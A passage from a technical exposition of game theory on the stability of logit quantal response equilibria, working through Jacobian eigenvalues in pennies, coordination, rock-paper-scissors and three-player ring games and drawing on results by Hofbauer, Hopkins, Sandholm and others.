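F computes payoffs from probabilities and then choices from payoffs, so by the chain rule DF is a product of two kinds of matrix. For two players, let A be player 1's payoff matrix and B player 2's, with a row for each of the player's own actions. Let D₁ and D₂ be the derivatives of their choice functions, which for logit are λ(diag(p) − pp′). The blocks of DF are:

| | Change in player 1's probabilities | Change in player 2's probabilities |
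|---|---|---|
| Player 1's response | 0 | D₁A |
| Player 2's response | D₂B | 0 |

With more players, the block for player j's influence on player i is Dᵢ times the matrix of rates at which i's payoffs change with j's probabilities. If every player has two actions, each block is a single number, equal to player i's response rate λp(1 − p) times the rate at which i's payoff advantage changes with j's probability.

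The diagonal blocks of DF are zero because a player's expected payoff from an action depends only on what the other players do. The eigenvalues of DF therefore sum to zero.

With two players, an eigenvector of DF consists of a change v for player 1 and a change w for player 2. Then D₁Aw = μv and D₂Bv = μw, and substituting one into the other gives D₁AD₂Bv = μ²v. The nonzero eigenvalues of DF are thus the square roots of the nonzero eigenvalues of D₁AD₂B, and if μ is an eigenvalue, so is −μ. A real eigenvalue below −1 therefore always comes with one above 1, so gradual adjustment can stabilise an equilibrium that is unstable under iteration only if some eigenvalues are complex.

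Stability depends only on the eigenvalues for changes that keep each player's probabilities summing to one. Suppose two players play rock-paper-scissors and the loser pays the winner 1. At the equilibrium where both choose uniformly, DF is a six-by-six matrix with eigenvalues iλ/√3 and −iλ/√3, each twice, and zero twice. The two zeros belong to changes that raise all three of a player's probabilities by the same amount, so we ignore them. The other four have absolute value λ/√3, so iteration is locally stable for λ below √3 ≈ 1.73.

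Including the zeros would have done no harm here, because the logit formula returns probabilities that sum to one even if its inputs do not. But suppose we add 5(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1) to the formula for player 1's first probability, where the x's are player 1's old probabilities. The added term is zero at every possible profile, so the game and the players are unchanged, but DF gains an eigenvalue of 5. This problem does not arise when each player has two actions and we track one probability per player.

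### The matching pennies game

In the lopsided pennies game, Column's response p falls with Row's probability q at rate 4λp(1 − p), and Row's response rises with p at rate 12λq(1 − q). The two eigenvalues are the square roots of the product of these rates, with its negative sign:

μ = ±iλ√48 √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

At λ = 0.5, where p ≈ 0.368 and q ≈ 0.770, the rates are −0.47 and 1.06. Suppose Column's probability of Left is 0.0100 too high. Row's probability of Up is then 0.0106 too high after one round, Column's is 0.0049 too low after two, Row's is 0.0053 too low after three, and Column's is 0.0024 too high after four. Play spirals inwards, making a quarter turn each round. The disturbance grows slightly in the first round, but over two rounds its size is multiplied by 0.49. This averages 0.70 per round, which is the modulus of μ.

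At λ = 0.8, the equations are q = L(9.6p − 1.6) and p = L(1.6 − 3.2q). Solving them by trial as before gives p ≈ 0.294 and q ≈ 0.773. The rates are −0.66 and 1.68, so two rounds multiply the size of a disturbance by 1.12, and play spirals away from the fixed point.

| λ | p | q | Modulus of μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.770 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.294 | 0.773 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 0.168 | 0.540 | 12.9 |

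The fixed point barely moves between the first two rows, but players respond more sharply as λ rises, and the modulus passes 1 around λ = 0.75. Above that value, iteration settles into a cycle of four rounds. At λ = 0.8, Column's probability of Left swings between about 0.20 and 0.43, and at λ = 1 between 0.12 and 0.63.

Under partial adjustment, the general limit on the step size becomes α < 2/(1 + |μ|²), because the eigenvalues have zero real part. At λ = 10, the step size must be below 0.012 for stability. Under the differential equation, the fixed point is asymptotically stable for every λ.

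| Property of the pennies game | Range of λ |
|---|---|
| F is guaranteed to be a contraction | below 1/3 |
| Applying F twice is guaranteed to be a contraction in p | below 0.58 |
| Fixed point locally stable under iteration | up to about 0.75 |
| Locally stable with steps of α = 1/2 | up to about 1.34 |
| Locally stable with steps of α = 1/10 | up to about 3.4 |
| Locally stable with steps of α = 1/100 | up to about 10.9 |
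| Stable under the differential equation | every λ |

The conditions in the first two rows guarantee convergence from every starting profile, and the contraction test also bounds its speed. For this game, Wang's theorem implies that each round of iteration multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most 3λ, which is 0.9 at λ = 0.3. At this λ, the Jacobian's eigenvalues at the fixed point have modulus 0.46, so play near the fixed point converges much faster than the bound guarantees.

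The eigenvalues determine only local stability, but for the differential equation in this game a short argument establishes global stability too. The drift in p falls at rate 1 as p rises, and the drift in q falls at rate 1 as q rises, so the dynamic shrinks the area of any patch of profiles at rate 2. Play therefore can't follow a closed loop, because the dynamic would carry the region inside the loop onto itself and leave its area unchanged. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a path in a bounded part of the plane that doesn't approach a rest point must approach a closed loop, so every path leads to the one equilibrium.

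The differential equation has eigenvalues −1 ± i|μ|, so a disturbance near the fixed point shrinks like exp(−t) at every precision. But at λ = 10, play makes about two full turns while the disturbance falls to 37% of its size, and discrete steps must be short enough to follow these turns. The best step size at λ = 10 is about 0.006, which removes only 0.3% of the disturbance each round, so halving it takes about 230 rounds. More generally, for equilibria whose eigenvalues are purely imaginary, So and Ma prove that a step size of order 1/λ² is enough for stability and that the number of rounds needed grows like λ², apart from logarithmic factors. When noise is high, partial steps can converge faster than full steps. At λ = 0.5, a step of two thirds multiplies disturbances by 0.57 each round, compared with 0.70 for full steps.

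Players might also take turns. Zhuang, Di and Wu (2018), in *Stability of Mixed-Strategy-Based Iterative Logit Quantal Response Dynamics in Game Theory*, classify logit equilibria as stable or unstable under a process in which player 1 responds to player 2's last probabilities and player 2 then responds to player 1's new ones. When each player has two actions, every full round multiplies a disturbance in player 2's probability by the product of the two response rates. That product is μ², so the threshold is the same as for simultaneous iteration. In the pennies game, the product is −0.49 at λ = 0.5 and −1.12 at λ = 0.8.

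### Overshooting in a crowd

The order and size of the moves matter much more with many players. In the earlier game with 101 players, each player is linked to all the others and earns 1 for each one they fail to match. Everyone choosing A with probability 1/2 is an equilibrium, and it is the only one when λ is below 2. At this equilibrium, each player's response rate is λ/4, and the advantage of A falls at rate 2 as any other player's probability of A rises, so every off-diagonal entry of DF is −λ/2. The eigenvalues are −50λ, for equal changes by all players, and λ/2, for changes that sum to zero across players.

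At λ = 1, iteration does not converge. Suppose each player chooses A 51% of the time. With 100 other players, the advantage of A is −2, so in the next round each player chooses A only 12% of the time. The advantage of A is then 76, so almost everyone chooses A in the following round, and from then on the players all switch back and forth together.

Gradual adjustment removes this instability. The eigenvalue −50 is far to the left of the line a = 1, so play returns to fifty-fifty under the differential equation. Partial adjustment also restores fifty-fifty if α, the share of players who adjust in each round, is below 2/51, or about 4%. Turn-taking does so after small disturbances for every λ below 2, even with full responses, because each player sees a crowd that earlier movers have already partly corrected.

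### When no step size helps

The middle equilibrium of the two-player coordination game is different. At p = 1/2, both response rates are λ/4 and both payoff advantages rise at rate 2, so the eigenvalues are μ = ±λ/2. All three processes return to the fixed point when λ is below 2. Above 2, partial adjustment multiplies one kind of disturbance by

1 − α + αλ/2 = 1 + α(λ/2 − 1),

which is more than 1 for every positive α. Smaller steps only make play leave more slowly.

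At λ = 3, the eigenvalues are 1.5 and −1.5. The eigenvalue −1.5 applies when one player moves towards A and the other moves towards B by the same amount. If player 1 starts by choosing A 60% of the time and player 2 starts at 40%, they swap roles at each iteration and move further from fifty-fifty. Eventually, one chooses A 93% of the time while the other chooses it 7% of the time, and they keep switching. A step size below 0.8 prevents this, and the differential equation returns both players to fifty-fifty from that exact start.

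But the eigenvalue 1.5 applies to disturbances that move both players in the same direction. If player 2 starts at 41% instead of 40%, the two probabilities first approach each other under the differential equation, and then both rise to 93%. At the two outer equilibria, the eigenvalues are about ±0.39, because players who are nearly certain of their choice hardly respond to small changes. All three processes return to these equilibria after a small disturbance.

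Goeree and colleagues make the same point with a graph of the effort game, where the middle equilibrium separates the starting points that lead to high effort from those that lead to low effort. They also note that, oddly, the probability of high effort at the middle equilibrium falls when the cost of effort falls. At λ = 10, cutting the cost from 0.40 to 0.35 lowers that probability from 0.33 to 0.23.

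The eigenvalue explains why. Let r = λp(1 − p) be the response rate, about 2.2 at the middle point. Cutting the cost by δ raises the response directly by about rδ. The equilibrium must then shift by an amount Δ that also includes the response to the shift itself, so Δ = rδ + μΔ, or

Δ = rδ / (1 − μ).

At an equilibrium with μ below 1, lowering the cost of effort raises the probability of high effort. At the middle equilibrium μ is also 2.2, because the advantage p − 0.4 rises one for one with p. The denominator 1 − μ is therefore negative, and the cost cut lowers the equilibrium probability of high effort from 0.33 to 0.23. The cut still makes the high-effort equilibrium easier to reach, because players now move to it from any shared starting probability above 0.23, rather than above 0.33.

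A fixed point with index −1 has this kind of instability. It has a real eigenvalue above 1, so it is unstable under iteration, under partial adjustment at every step size, and under the differential equation. In games with two players and two actions each, the index fully determines stability under the differential equation. The two eigenvalues are ±√c for some number c, so the determinant of I − DF is 1 − c, which is positive exactly when both eigenvalues have real parts below 1.

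In larger games, a complex pair of eigenvalues can have a real part above 1 while the index stays at +1. Suppose two players each choose one of three actions arranged in a circle. Player 1 earns 1 by matching player 2, and player 2 earns 1 by being one action ahead of player 1. Shapley's 1964 example has this form. At the uniform equilibrium, D₁AD₂B has the eigenvalues (λ/3)² exp(±2πi/3), so the eigenvalues of DF have modulus λ/3 and real parts of λ/6 and −λ/6. Iteration becomes unstable at λ = 3. Between 3 and 6, small enough steps still return play to the equilibrium. Above 6, no step size does, although the determinant is positive at every λ and no second equilibrium has branched off from the uniform one.

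### Raising precision until play stops settling

Compte (2025), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, uses the loss of stability to predict how precise players will become. He assumes that people can refine their estimates of what each action earns only while the others' behaviour doesn't change. He starts at λ = 0, lets iteration settle, raises λ slightly, lets iteration settle again, and stops when iteration no longer settles. In the pennies game, this would stop at λ ≈ 0.75, with p ≈ 0.30 and q ≈ 0.78. The probabilities at the stopping point don't depend on the unit of payoff, because λ and the payoffs enter DF only as a product.

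However, the prediction depends heavily on the choice of iteration. With half steps, the pennies players could raise λ to about 1.34, and under the differential equation they could raise it without limit. Compte acknowledges that more gradual adaptation would improve convergence and move the predictions closer to Nash equilibrium.

Stability can also return at a higher precision. Compte gives a symmetric game with four actions, in which action 1 earns 2 against action 3, action 2 earns 2 against action 1, and action 3 earns 2 against action 2, as in rock-paper-scissors. Against each of these three actions, action 4 earns the same as action 1. Against action 4, action 4 earns 1 and action 1 earns θ < 1. Every other payoff is zero. The only pure equilibrium is for both players to choose action 4.

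At θ = 0.7, iteration converges for λ up to 2.62, where players still choose action 4 only 34% of the time. Between 2.62 and 7.24 it cycles. Action 1 is nearly as good as action 4, so players use it often enough to make action 2 attractive, which makes action 3 attractive, and so on. Above 7.24 iteration converges again, and as λ grows players choose action 4 almost every time. The response rate λp(1 − p) then goes to zero because p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially in λ. At θ = 0.9, where action 1 is an even closer substitute for action 4, the unstable range runs from 2.42 to 29.

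## Which games have stable fixed points when noise is small?

In Compte's four-action game, iteration settled again at high precision once players chose action 4 almost every time. It also settles at high precision near every strict Nash equilibrium, where each player would lose by switching to any other action. Equilibria in which players mix between actions are harder to keep stable as noise falls. This difference is clearest under the perturbed best response dynamic, because gradual adjustment removes the overshooting that full steps cause. Under this dynamic, a fixed point is asymptotically stable if every eigenvalue of DF has real part below 1.

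### Strict equilibria and mixed equilibria

At a strict equilibrium, the best action beats every alternative by at least some margin c. Near it, a logit player chooses each alternative with probability at most about exp(−λc), so the response rates and DF shrink to zero as λ grows. In the effort game where high effort costs an extra 0.4, the eigenvalues at the high-effort equilibrium are about ±0.025 at λ = 10 and ±0.0001 at λ = 20. Play returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance, whether players adjust gradually or all at once. The low-effort equilibrium and mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma are stable for the same reason, so stability doesn't depend on whether the equilibrium is good for the players.

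At an equilibrium where every action has positive probability, the response rates grow in proportion to λ instead. DF is then close to λN, where N is a fixed matrix that depends on the payoffs and the equilibrium probabilities. The eigenvalues of N sum to zero, like those of DF, so if one has a negative real part, another must have a positive real part.

Let r be the largest real part among the eigenvalues of N. If r is positive, DF has an eigenvalue whose real part is about λr, so the fixed point becomes unstable once λ exceeds roughly 1/r. A mixed equilibrium can therefore stay stable as noise vanishes only if all the eigenvalues of N are purely imaginary. In that case the players' responses rotate a disturbance without amplifying it, and the −x term in dx/dt = F(x) − x damps it.

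Some mixed equilibria leave some actions unused. With logit choice, the response rates of the unused actions vanish exponentially as the noise falls, so the equilibrium has the same stability as in the smaller game without them. Hofbauer and Hopkins prove this for logit and use it to show that partly mixed equilibria of some games are unstable. They could not prove it for noise in general, because the response rate of an unused action might not shrink fast enough to offset the falling noise.

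### When interests are opposed

In the lopsided pennies game, the eigenvalues are purely imaginary at every λ. Hofbauer and Hopkins show that this holds for every two-player game that, like this one, becomes zero-sum after rescaling. They call these rescaled zero-sum games.

We can test whether a game is a rescaled zero-sum or partnership game without finding the rescaling. Let A and B be the payoff matrices of players 1 and 2, and let ξ and η be small shifts in their respective probabilities, each summing to zero. Then ξ·Aη is how much player 2's shift η changes player 1's gain from the shift ξ, and η·Bξ is the same quantity for player 2. The game is rescaled zero-sum if η·Bξ = c ξ·Aη for all shifts and some negative number c. If c is positive, it is a rescaled partnership game, in which both players receive the same payoff after rescaling.

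When each player has two actions, the test uses only one number per player, a₁₁ + a₂₂ − a₁₂ − a₂₁. In the pennies game this number is 12 for Row and −4 for Column, so c = −1/3. In the effort game it is 1 for both players, so the game is a partnership game. Almost every two-by-two game is one type or the other, since the test fails only if one of the numbers is zero.

The proof of stability uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path of the dynamic except at a rest point, much as a ball in a bowl loses height. If it has a single lowest point, every path must lead there. Let x and y be the players' current probabilities and let F₁ and F₂ be their noisy best responses to each other. With logit choice, the function is

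V = (1/λ) [ D(x‖F₁) + h D(y‖F₂) ], where h = −1/c,

and D is relative entropy. V adds up what each player could gain, after the entropy cost, by switching to the noisy best response. This is the sum that earlier proved uniqueness, but with player 2's gain multiplied by h.

Two things change V over time. Each player moves towards the current noisy best response, which uses up some of the gain. At the same time the opponent moves, which changes what each action is worth. This second effect adds (F₁ − x)·A(F₂ − y) to player 1's gain and (F₂ − y)·B(F₁ − x) to player 2's. In a rescaled zero-sum game, these two amounts cancel after the second is multiplied by h, which leaves

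dV/dt = −V − (1/λ) [ D(F₁‖x) + h D(F₂‖y) ].

Relative entropy is never negative, so V shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t), whatever the precision. For example, suppose both pennies players start at fifty-fifty with λ = 10. Column has nothing to gain, and Row could gain 2 in payoff at an extra cost of 0.07, so V = 1.93. By t = 5, V is at most 0.013. Hofbauer and Hopkins prove that V also falls for other kinds of noise if the cost of precision is strictly convex and becomes infinitely steep as any probability approaches zero. They call such noise admissible.

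### When interests are shared

In a partnership game, the two players' effects on each other add up instead of cancelling. Suppose that both players always receive the same payoff. Hofbauer and Hopkins show that the function

U = common payoff + (1/λ) × (entropy of x + entropy of y)

rises along every path except at a fixed point. Every path therefore approaches the set of fixed points, and play can never cycle. The stable fixed points are the peaks of U.

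The coordination game, where matching pays 1, shows how noise changes the peaks of U. Suppose both players choose A with probability (1 + m)/2. Close to m = 0, the common payoff rises by m²/2 and the entropy term falls by m²/λ. The fall is larger when λ is below 2, so fifty-fifty is the peak, but when λ is above 2 it is a saddle. At λ = 3, U is about 0.96 at fifty-fifty and 1.04 at the two outer equilibria.

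Mixed equilibria of rescaled partnership games always become saddles when noise is small enough. The eigenvalues of DF are the positive and negative square roots of the eigenvalues of D₁AD₂B, which are all real and positive. With n actions for each player, DF therefore has n − 1 positive and n − 1 negative eigenvalues, whose sizes grow in proportion to λ. For example, if two players coordinate on one of three actions, the eigenvalues at the uniform equilibrium are λ/3 and −λ/3, each twice. Above λ = 3, play moves away from this equilibrium in two directions and returns in two others, so only starting points on a lower-dimensional surface lead to it.

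For most partnership games, then, play ends up near a strict equilibrium when there is little noise. Games with a continuum of Nash equilibria can be exceptions. Hofbauer and Hopkins give the example of a small ultimatum game, in which one player offers a division of money and the other accepts or rejects it. With noise, this game can have a stable point that isn't close to any equilibrium in definite actions.

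Hofbauer and Sandholm extend the result on U to potential games with any number of players, where all the players' incentives follow from one shared function. *Evolution in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2005) extends the result to large populations whose payoffs need not be linear, as when drivers choose roads and each road's delay depends on its traffic.

### When higher actions encourage higher actions

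Players with different payoffs may still have reason to move in the same direction. A game is supermodular, or has strategic complements, if we can order each player's actions so that moving to a higher action becomes more worthwhile when the others choose higher actions. Price competition can work this way, since when one firm raises its price, a higher price becomes more attractive to its rival.

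Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that, with payoff shocks, each player's noisy response then moves up whenever the others move up. Here "up" means that the probability of choosing an action above any given level rises. The game therefore has a lowest and a highest fixed point. To find the lowest, we start with everyone choosing the lowest action and apply F repeatedly, which can only move the players up. In the effort game at λ = 10, this leads to high effort with probability 0.02. Starting with everyone choosing high effort leads to 0.997, and every other fixed point lies between these two. If a game's lowest and highest fixed points are the same, every path of the perturbed best response dynamic converges to that point.

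If there are several fixed points, paths from almost all starting points still converge to one of them. The exceptions lie on thin surfaces between the basins of attraction. Hofbauer and Sandholm describe a ring of five or more players in which each wants to match the next player. Almost every path leads to everyone choosing the same action. With logit choice and a payoff of 1 for matching, the eigenvalues at fifty-fifty are evenly spaced around a circle of radius λ/2. When λ is above about 6.5, a ring of five has more than one unstable direction, and almost all paths that start on the surface between the two basins cycle forever. A tiny push off the surface sends play to one of the two stable points.

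Complements also make mixed equilibria unstable. If we describe play by the probabilities of choosing above each level, DF has no negative entries. The Perron-Frobenius theorem then implies that DF has a real eigenvalue at least as large in modulus as every other. At a fully mixed equilibrium where every action matters to somebody, this eigenvalue is positive, grows with λ and eventually exceeds 1. Hofbauer and Hopkins cite a 2002 paper by Echenique and Edlin that proves a very general result of this kind for learning rules similar to fictitious play.

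The results for games with strategic complements depend on the source of the noise. In a shock model, probability always moves towards the action whose payoff rose most, but this can fail under some convex costs of precision, and then the players' responses need not all move up together. The results for zero-sum and potential games hold for both kinds of noise.

### Which mixed equilibria survive every kind of noise?

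Outside these classes, stability can depend on the form of the noise. Hofbauer and Hopkins prove that if an isolated, fully mixed equilibrium of a two-player game is stable under every admissible noise, however small, then the game is a rescaled zero-sum game.

The proof constructs noise that makes the fixed point unstable. Suppose there are shifts ξ and η for which ξ·Aη and η·Bξ are both positive. Each player's shift then becomes more profitable when the other player makes theirs. If a payoff change and a shift have a positive product, some admissible noise makes the player respond to that change with exactly that shift. So we can choose noise for which player 1 responds to η with ξ and player 2 responds to ξ with η. The disturbance then reinforces itself, and the corresponding eigenvalue of DF grows without limit as noise falls. Such a pair of shifts exists unless the players' interests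 are exactly opposed, up to rescaling.

A game with three hiding places in a row illustrates this. The seeker earns 1 for looking in the right place. The hider loses 3 if found at either end, 2 if found in the middle, and 1 if the seeker looks in a place next to theirs. Each cell gives the seeker's payoff, then the hider's.

| | Seeker looks Left | Seeker looks Middle | Seeker looks Right |
|---|---|---|---|
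| Hider in Left | 1, −3 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Hider in Middle | 0, −1 | 1, −2 | 0, −1 |
| Hider in Right | 0, 0 | 0, −1 | 1, −3 |

In equilibrium, both players choose each place a third of the time. This game is not rescaled zero-sum. Suppose the seeker moves some probability from Middle to Left, and the hider moves probability to Right, taking twice as much from Middle as from Left. The seeker gains from the shift to Left because the hider is now less likely to be in Middle than in Left, and the hider gains from the shift to Right because the seeker is now looking further from Right.

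Under logit choice the equilibrium is nevertheless stable at every λ, because the eigenvalues of DF, ±iλ/√3 and ±iλ/3, are all purely imaginary. To make it unstable, we need players who treat some places as closer substitutes than others. Suppose that both players still choose uniformly when payoffs are equal, but that payoff differences move the hider's probability between Left and Middle at the rate 6k and between any other two places at the rate k. For the seeker, the rate is 6k between Middle and Right and k between any other two places. Then D₁AD₂B has eigenvalues of about (−63 ± 24i)k², and DF has a pair of eigenvalues with real part 1.5k. As noise falls, k rises, and the equilibrium becomes unstable when k passes about 0.66.

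Correlated payoff shocks can produce responses like these, so shocks alone are enough to destabilise a mixed equilibrium in the hiding game. Hofbauer and Hopkins conjecture that the same is true in every game that is not rescaled zero-sum. They have not proved this, because their proof of instability allows any convex cost of precision, including costs that no shock model can reproduce.

Ellison and Fudenberg (1998), in *Learning Purified Mixed Equilibria*, studied games with three actions for each player, where the noise comes from differences in taste among the members of a large population. They found that when these differences are small, whether an equilibrium is stable often depends on how tastes are distributed. They also found that learning can sometimes justify a mixed equilibrium outside two-by-two games. For example, the fully mixed equilibria of zero-sum games are stable except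 in special cases.

Three actions allow more possibilities than two because D₁AD₂B then has two eigenvalues. With two actions, it is a single number, and its sign distinguishes the zero-sum case from the partnership case. With three actions, if both eigenvalues are real, negative and distinct, their square roots are purely imaginary and the equilibrium is stable at small noise. The eigenvalues stay real and negative after a slight change in the payoffs, so this stability does not require exact payoffs. If either eigenvalue is positive, or if the two are complex, the equilibrium becomes unstable once the noise is small enough.

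According to Hofbauer and Hopkins, Ellison and Fudenberg also ran a Monte Carlo experiment, which suggested that a significant proportion of the games with mixed equilibria have one that is stable for at least some form of noise. This is a much easier test to pass than stability under every form of noise. Hofbauer and Hopkins call the choice between the two tests somewhat subjective, and prefer the stricter one because nobody knows what form people's noise takes. They also cite a 2003 result by Sandholm that any mixed equilibrium can be stable if one allows a broad enough set of perturbations.

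Some equilibria become unstable only when noise is very small. Suppose player 1 earns 1 for matching player 2's choice among three actions arranged in a circle. Player 2 loses 1 if they match and earns 0.1 for being one action ahead. Without the 0.1, the game would be zero-sum and its equilibrium stable at every λ. With it, the uniform equilibrium becomes unstable under logit choice only when λ exceeds about 71. At that precision, a payoff advantage of 0.1 makes an action about 1,200 times as likely as the alternative. Real players are rarely that sensitive to payoffs, so the equilibrium of a nearly zero-sum game may be stable in practice.

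### One population instead of two

The zero-trace argument assumes that a player's payoffs don't depend on that player's own probabilities. This assumption fails when people in a single population meet at random, because the population's mixture then affects its own payoffs. If A is the payoff matrix and x is the population's mixture, the dynamic is still dx/dt = F(x) − x, but DF is now DₓA, where Dₓ is the derivative of the choice function. The trace of DₓA can be negative, so all its eigenvalues can have negative real parts.

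An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is a mixture that earns more than any nearby mixture does when the population has shifted slightly to that nearby mixture. If it gives every action positive probability, the condition is that z·Az is negative for every shift z that sums to zero. In other words, actions that become more common become less profitable on average. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that the perturbed best response dynamic then converges to a single fixed point from every start. For logit choice, V = (1/λ) D(x‖F) now satisfies

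dV/dt = −V − (1/λ) D(F‖x) + z·Az, where z = F(x) − x.

Since z·Az is negative, V falls even faster than in a zero-sum game. Hofbauer and Sandholm extend this result in the 2005 paper to all large-population games with monotone payoffs, including models of traffic on congested roads.

Rock-paper-scissors is an example where z·Az is positive. Suppose a win pays a, a loss pays −b and a tie pays 0, with a and b positive. The centre, where a third of the population plays each action, is a fixed point at every λ.

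The equal mix is the only fixed point. Suppose that rock is the most common action at a fixed point. Logit players choose better actions more often, so rock must earn at least as much as paper. Paper's payoff minus rock's is a(r − s) + b(p − s), where r, p and s are the shares of the three actions. Since r is at least s, this difference can be zero or negative only if p is no larger than s. Scissors is then at least as common as paper, so it must earn at least as much. But scissors' payoff minus paper's is a(p − r) + b(s − r), and neither term is positive. Both must be zero, so all three shares are equal.

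At the centre, DₓA has the eigenvalues

μ = (λ/6) [ (b − a) ± i√3(a + b) ].

The centre is therefore stable when λ(b − a) is below 6 and unstable when it is above 6. It is stable at every λ if a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts, which makes the centre an ESS, or if the two amounts are equal, which makes the game zero-sum.

When losses are larger than wins, a tie is better than the average of a win and a loss. People who play a common action tie more often, so common actions tend to become more profitable, and z·Az equals (b − a)/2 times the squared length of z. Noise counteracts this effect. The bound on relative entropies used earlier to test for uniqueness implies that V still falls everywhere if λ(b − a) is below 4.

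| λ(b − a) | What happens in rock-paper-scissors |
|---|---|
| Below 4 | Every path leads to the centre |
| Between 4 and 6 | Play returns to the centre after small disturbances |
| Above 6 | Every path that doesn't start at the centre approaches a cycle |

The last row follows from the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem. The state of the population is a point in a triangle, and every path stays inside the triangle. The only rest point repels all nearby paths, so every path that starts elsewhere must approach a closed loop. With a = 1 and b = 2, the threshold is λ = 6. Near this threshold, the population circles the centre about once every 1.2 units of time, and the average person reconsiders their action about 1.2 times per circuit.

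Hommes and Ochea (2012), in *Multiple equilibria and limit cycles in evolutionary games with Logit Dynamics*, show that with three actions, stable cycles appear generically through a Hopf bifurcation, in which a complex pair of eigenvalues crosses into instability and a small cycle grows out of the fixed point. They contrast logit with the replicator dynamic, a standard model of evolution in which actions spread in proportion to their success, which has no generic Hopf bifurcation with three actions.

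The same rock-paper-scissors game is less stable when two separate populations play it. For any game with the same payoff matrix A and the same noise on both sides, Hofbauer and Hopkins show that the eigenvalues of DF are those of DₓA together with their negatives. If an eigenvalue of DₓA has a nonzero real part, either it or its negative has a positive real part. Two populations therefore leave the centre when λ|b − a| exceeds 6, even if a is larger than b and a single population would always return to it. This agrees with Ellison and Fudenberg's finding that mixed equilibria of symmetric games are generically unstable when the perturbations meet a condition they call balanced. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with a = b, is one of the exceptions to this instability.

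### Three players in a ring

In 1993 James Jordan published a three-player version of Matching Pennies. Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. Each earns 1 for success and loses 1 for failure. Under logit choice, the only fixed point is for everyone to play heads half the time. If player 1 plays heads more often, player 3 plays heads less often, and so does player 2, so player 1's response is to play heads less often. Because this response falls as player 1's probability of heads rises, the two can be equal at only one value.

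The advantage of heads for player 1 is 4p₂ − 2, where p₂ is player 2's probability of heads, and it rises at rate 4. The response rate at fifty-fifty is λ/4, so a change in player 2's probability produces λ times that change in player 1's. The Jacobian is

| | Change in player 1 | Change in player 2 | Change in player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's response | 0 | λ | 0 |
| Player 2's response | 0 | 0 | λ |
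| Player 3's response | −λ | 0 | 0 |

Three rounds of iteration multiply any disturbance by −λ³, so the eigenvalues are the cube roots of −λ³, namely −λ and λ(1/2 ± i√3/2). The complex pair has real part λ/2, which reaches 1 at λ = 2, where the fixed point loses stability. At that precision, a player certain of the relevant opponent's choice would pick the correct side 98% of the time. Under iteration, the fixed point loses stability earlier, at λ = 1, where all three eigenvalues have modulus 1.

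Two-player matching pennies behaves differently because the square roots of a negative number are purely imaginary, while its cube roots are not. With two players, each responds directly to the player they affect. In Jordan's ring, player 1's move affects player 3 first and then player 2, so the correction returns to player 1 late and partly reinforces the original movement. Longer rings lose stability at a lower λ. If three of four players want to match the next one and the fourth wants to differ, the threshold falls to λ = √2 ≈ 1.41.

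Benaïm and Hirsch (1999) prove in *Mixed Equilibria and Dynamical Systems Arising from Fictitious Play in Perturbed Games* that players who learn from past play almost surely fail to converge in a version of this game. This holds for broad ranges of payoffs if there isn't too much noise. A unique equilibrium can therefore be unstable even when every player has only two actions.

### Stability and collective rationality

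With more than two players, the zero-sum condition is not easy to generalise and does not guarantee stability. So and Ma use a condition on eigenvalues instead. Let J be the matrix of rates at which each player's payoffs change with the others' probabilities. DF is the product of J and the matrix of response rates, which has one positive definite block for each player. So and Ma call an equilibrium uniformly stable if DF has purely imaginary eigenvalues for every choice of these blocks, and locally uniformly stable if the same is true at all nearby profiles.

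If a unique, fully mixed equilibrium is locally uniformly stable, then for every noise in the class considered and every precision, the dynamic converges locally to the noisy equilibrium when steps are small enough. If the equilibrium isn't uniformly stable, some noise makes it unstable at low noise for every step size. Such equilibria are uniformly stable in two-player zero-sum games and in zero-sum networks built from pairwise games, because in suitable coordinates J is the negative of its own transpose. The equilibrium of Jordan's game is not uniformly stable.

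Convergence to the Nash equilibrium itself is slow. The noisy equilibrium's distance from it shrinks like 1/λ, but the number of rounds needed grows like λ², so after T rounds the remaining distance is of order 1/√T. Strict equilibria allow faster convergence because their response rates vanish.

So and Ma's main theorem is that a locally uniformly stable mixed equilibrium is strategically Pareto optimal, at least compared with nearby profiles. They call a profile strategically Pareto optimal if no joint change raises every player's strategic payoff, which is the part of the payoff that depends on the player's own choice. It equals what the player earns minus what they would earn by playing their equilibrium strategy while everyone else made the change.

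In the earlier coordination game, if the players raise their probabilities of A above one half by u and v, each player's strategic payoff is 2uv. Both gain if they move in the same direction, so the mixed equilibrium isn't strategically Pareto optimal, and it is unstable when noise is small. In the earlier lopsided pennies game, if Row changes the probability of Up by u and Column changes the probability of Left by v, Row's strategic payoff is 12uv and Column's is −4uv. Whenever one player gains, the other loses.

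The result of So and Ma does not mean that stable mixed equilibria are good outcomes in the ordinary sense. In the pennies game, both players earn more at the logit equilibrium with λ = 0.5 than at the Nash equilibrium, so the Nash equilibrium is not Pareto optimal in ordinary payoffs. Their definition of strategic Pareto optimality leaves out these gains because they come from the other player's behaviour, which a player does not control. The result also requires stability under every noise, not just logit noise. The equilibrium of the hiding game is stable under logit choice at every λ, but the two shifts described earlier raise both players' strategic payoffs.

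With three players, a strategically Pareto optimal equilibrium can be unstable, although So and Ma say in their introduction that an equilibrium without uniform stability cannot be strategically Pareto optimal. Their claim is true with two players. In Jordan's three-player game, if the players change their probabilities of heads by u, v and w, their strategic payoffs are 4uv, 4vw and −4uw. The product of these payoffs is −64u²v²w², which is never positive, so they cannot all be positive. The equilibrium is therefore strategically Pareto optimal, but it is unstable under logit choice whenever λ is above 2.

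## What happens to the fixed points as noise falls?

At λ = 0 every logit player chooses uniformly, so F has exactly one fixed point. As λ rises and noise falls, this fixed point moves, and others may appear. The fixed points for all values of λ form a set of curves, and any point these curves approach as λ goes to infinity is a Nash equilibrium.

### How a fixed point moves

Suppose x is a fixed point at precision λ, and we raise λ slightly. The response changes because players are more precise, and then again because the others' probabilities have changed. Adding the two effects gives dx = (∂F/∂λ) dλ + DF dx, so

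dx/dλ = (I − DF)⁻¹ ∂F/∂λ.

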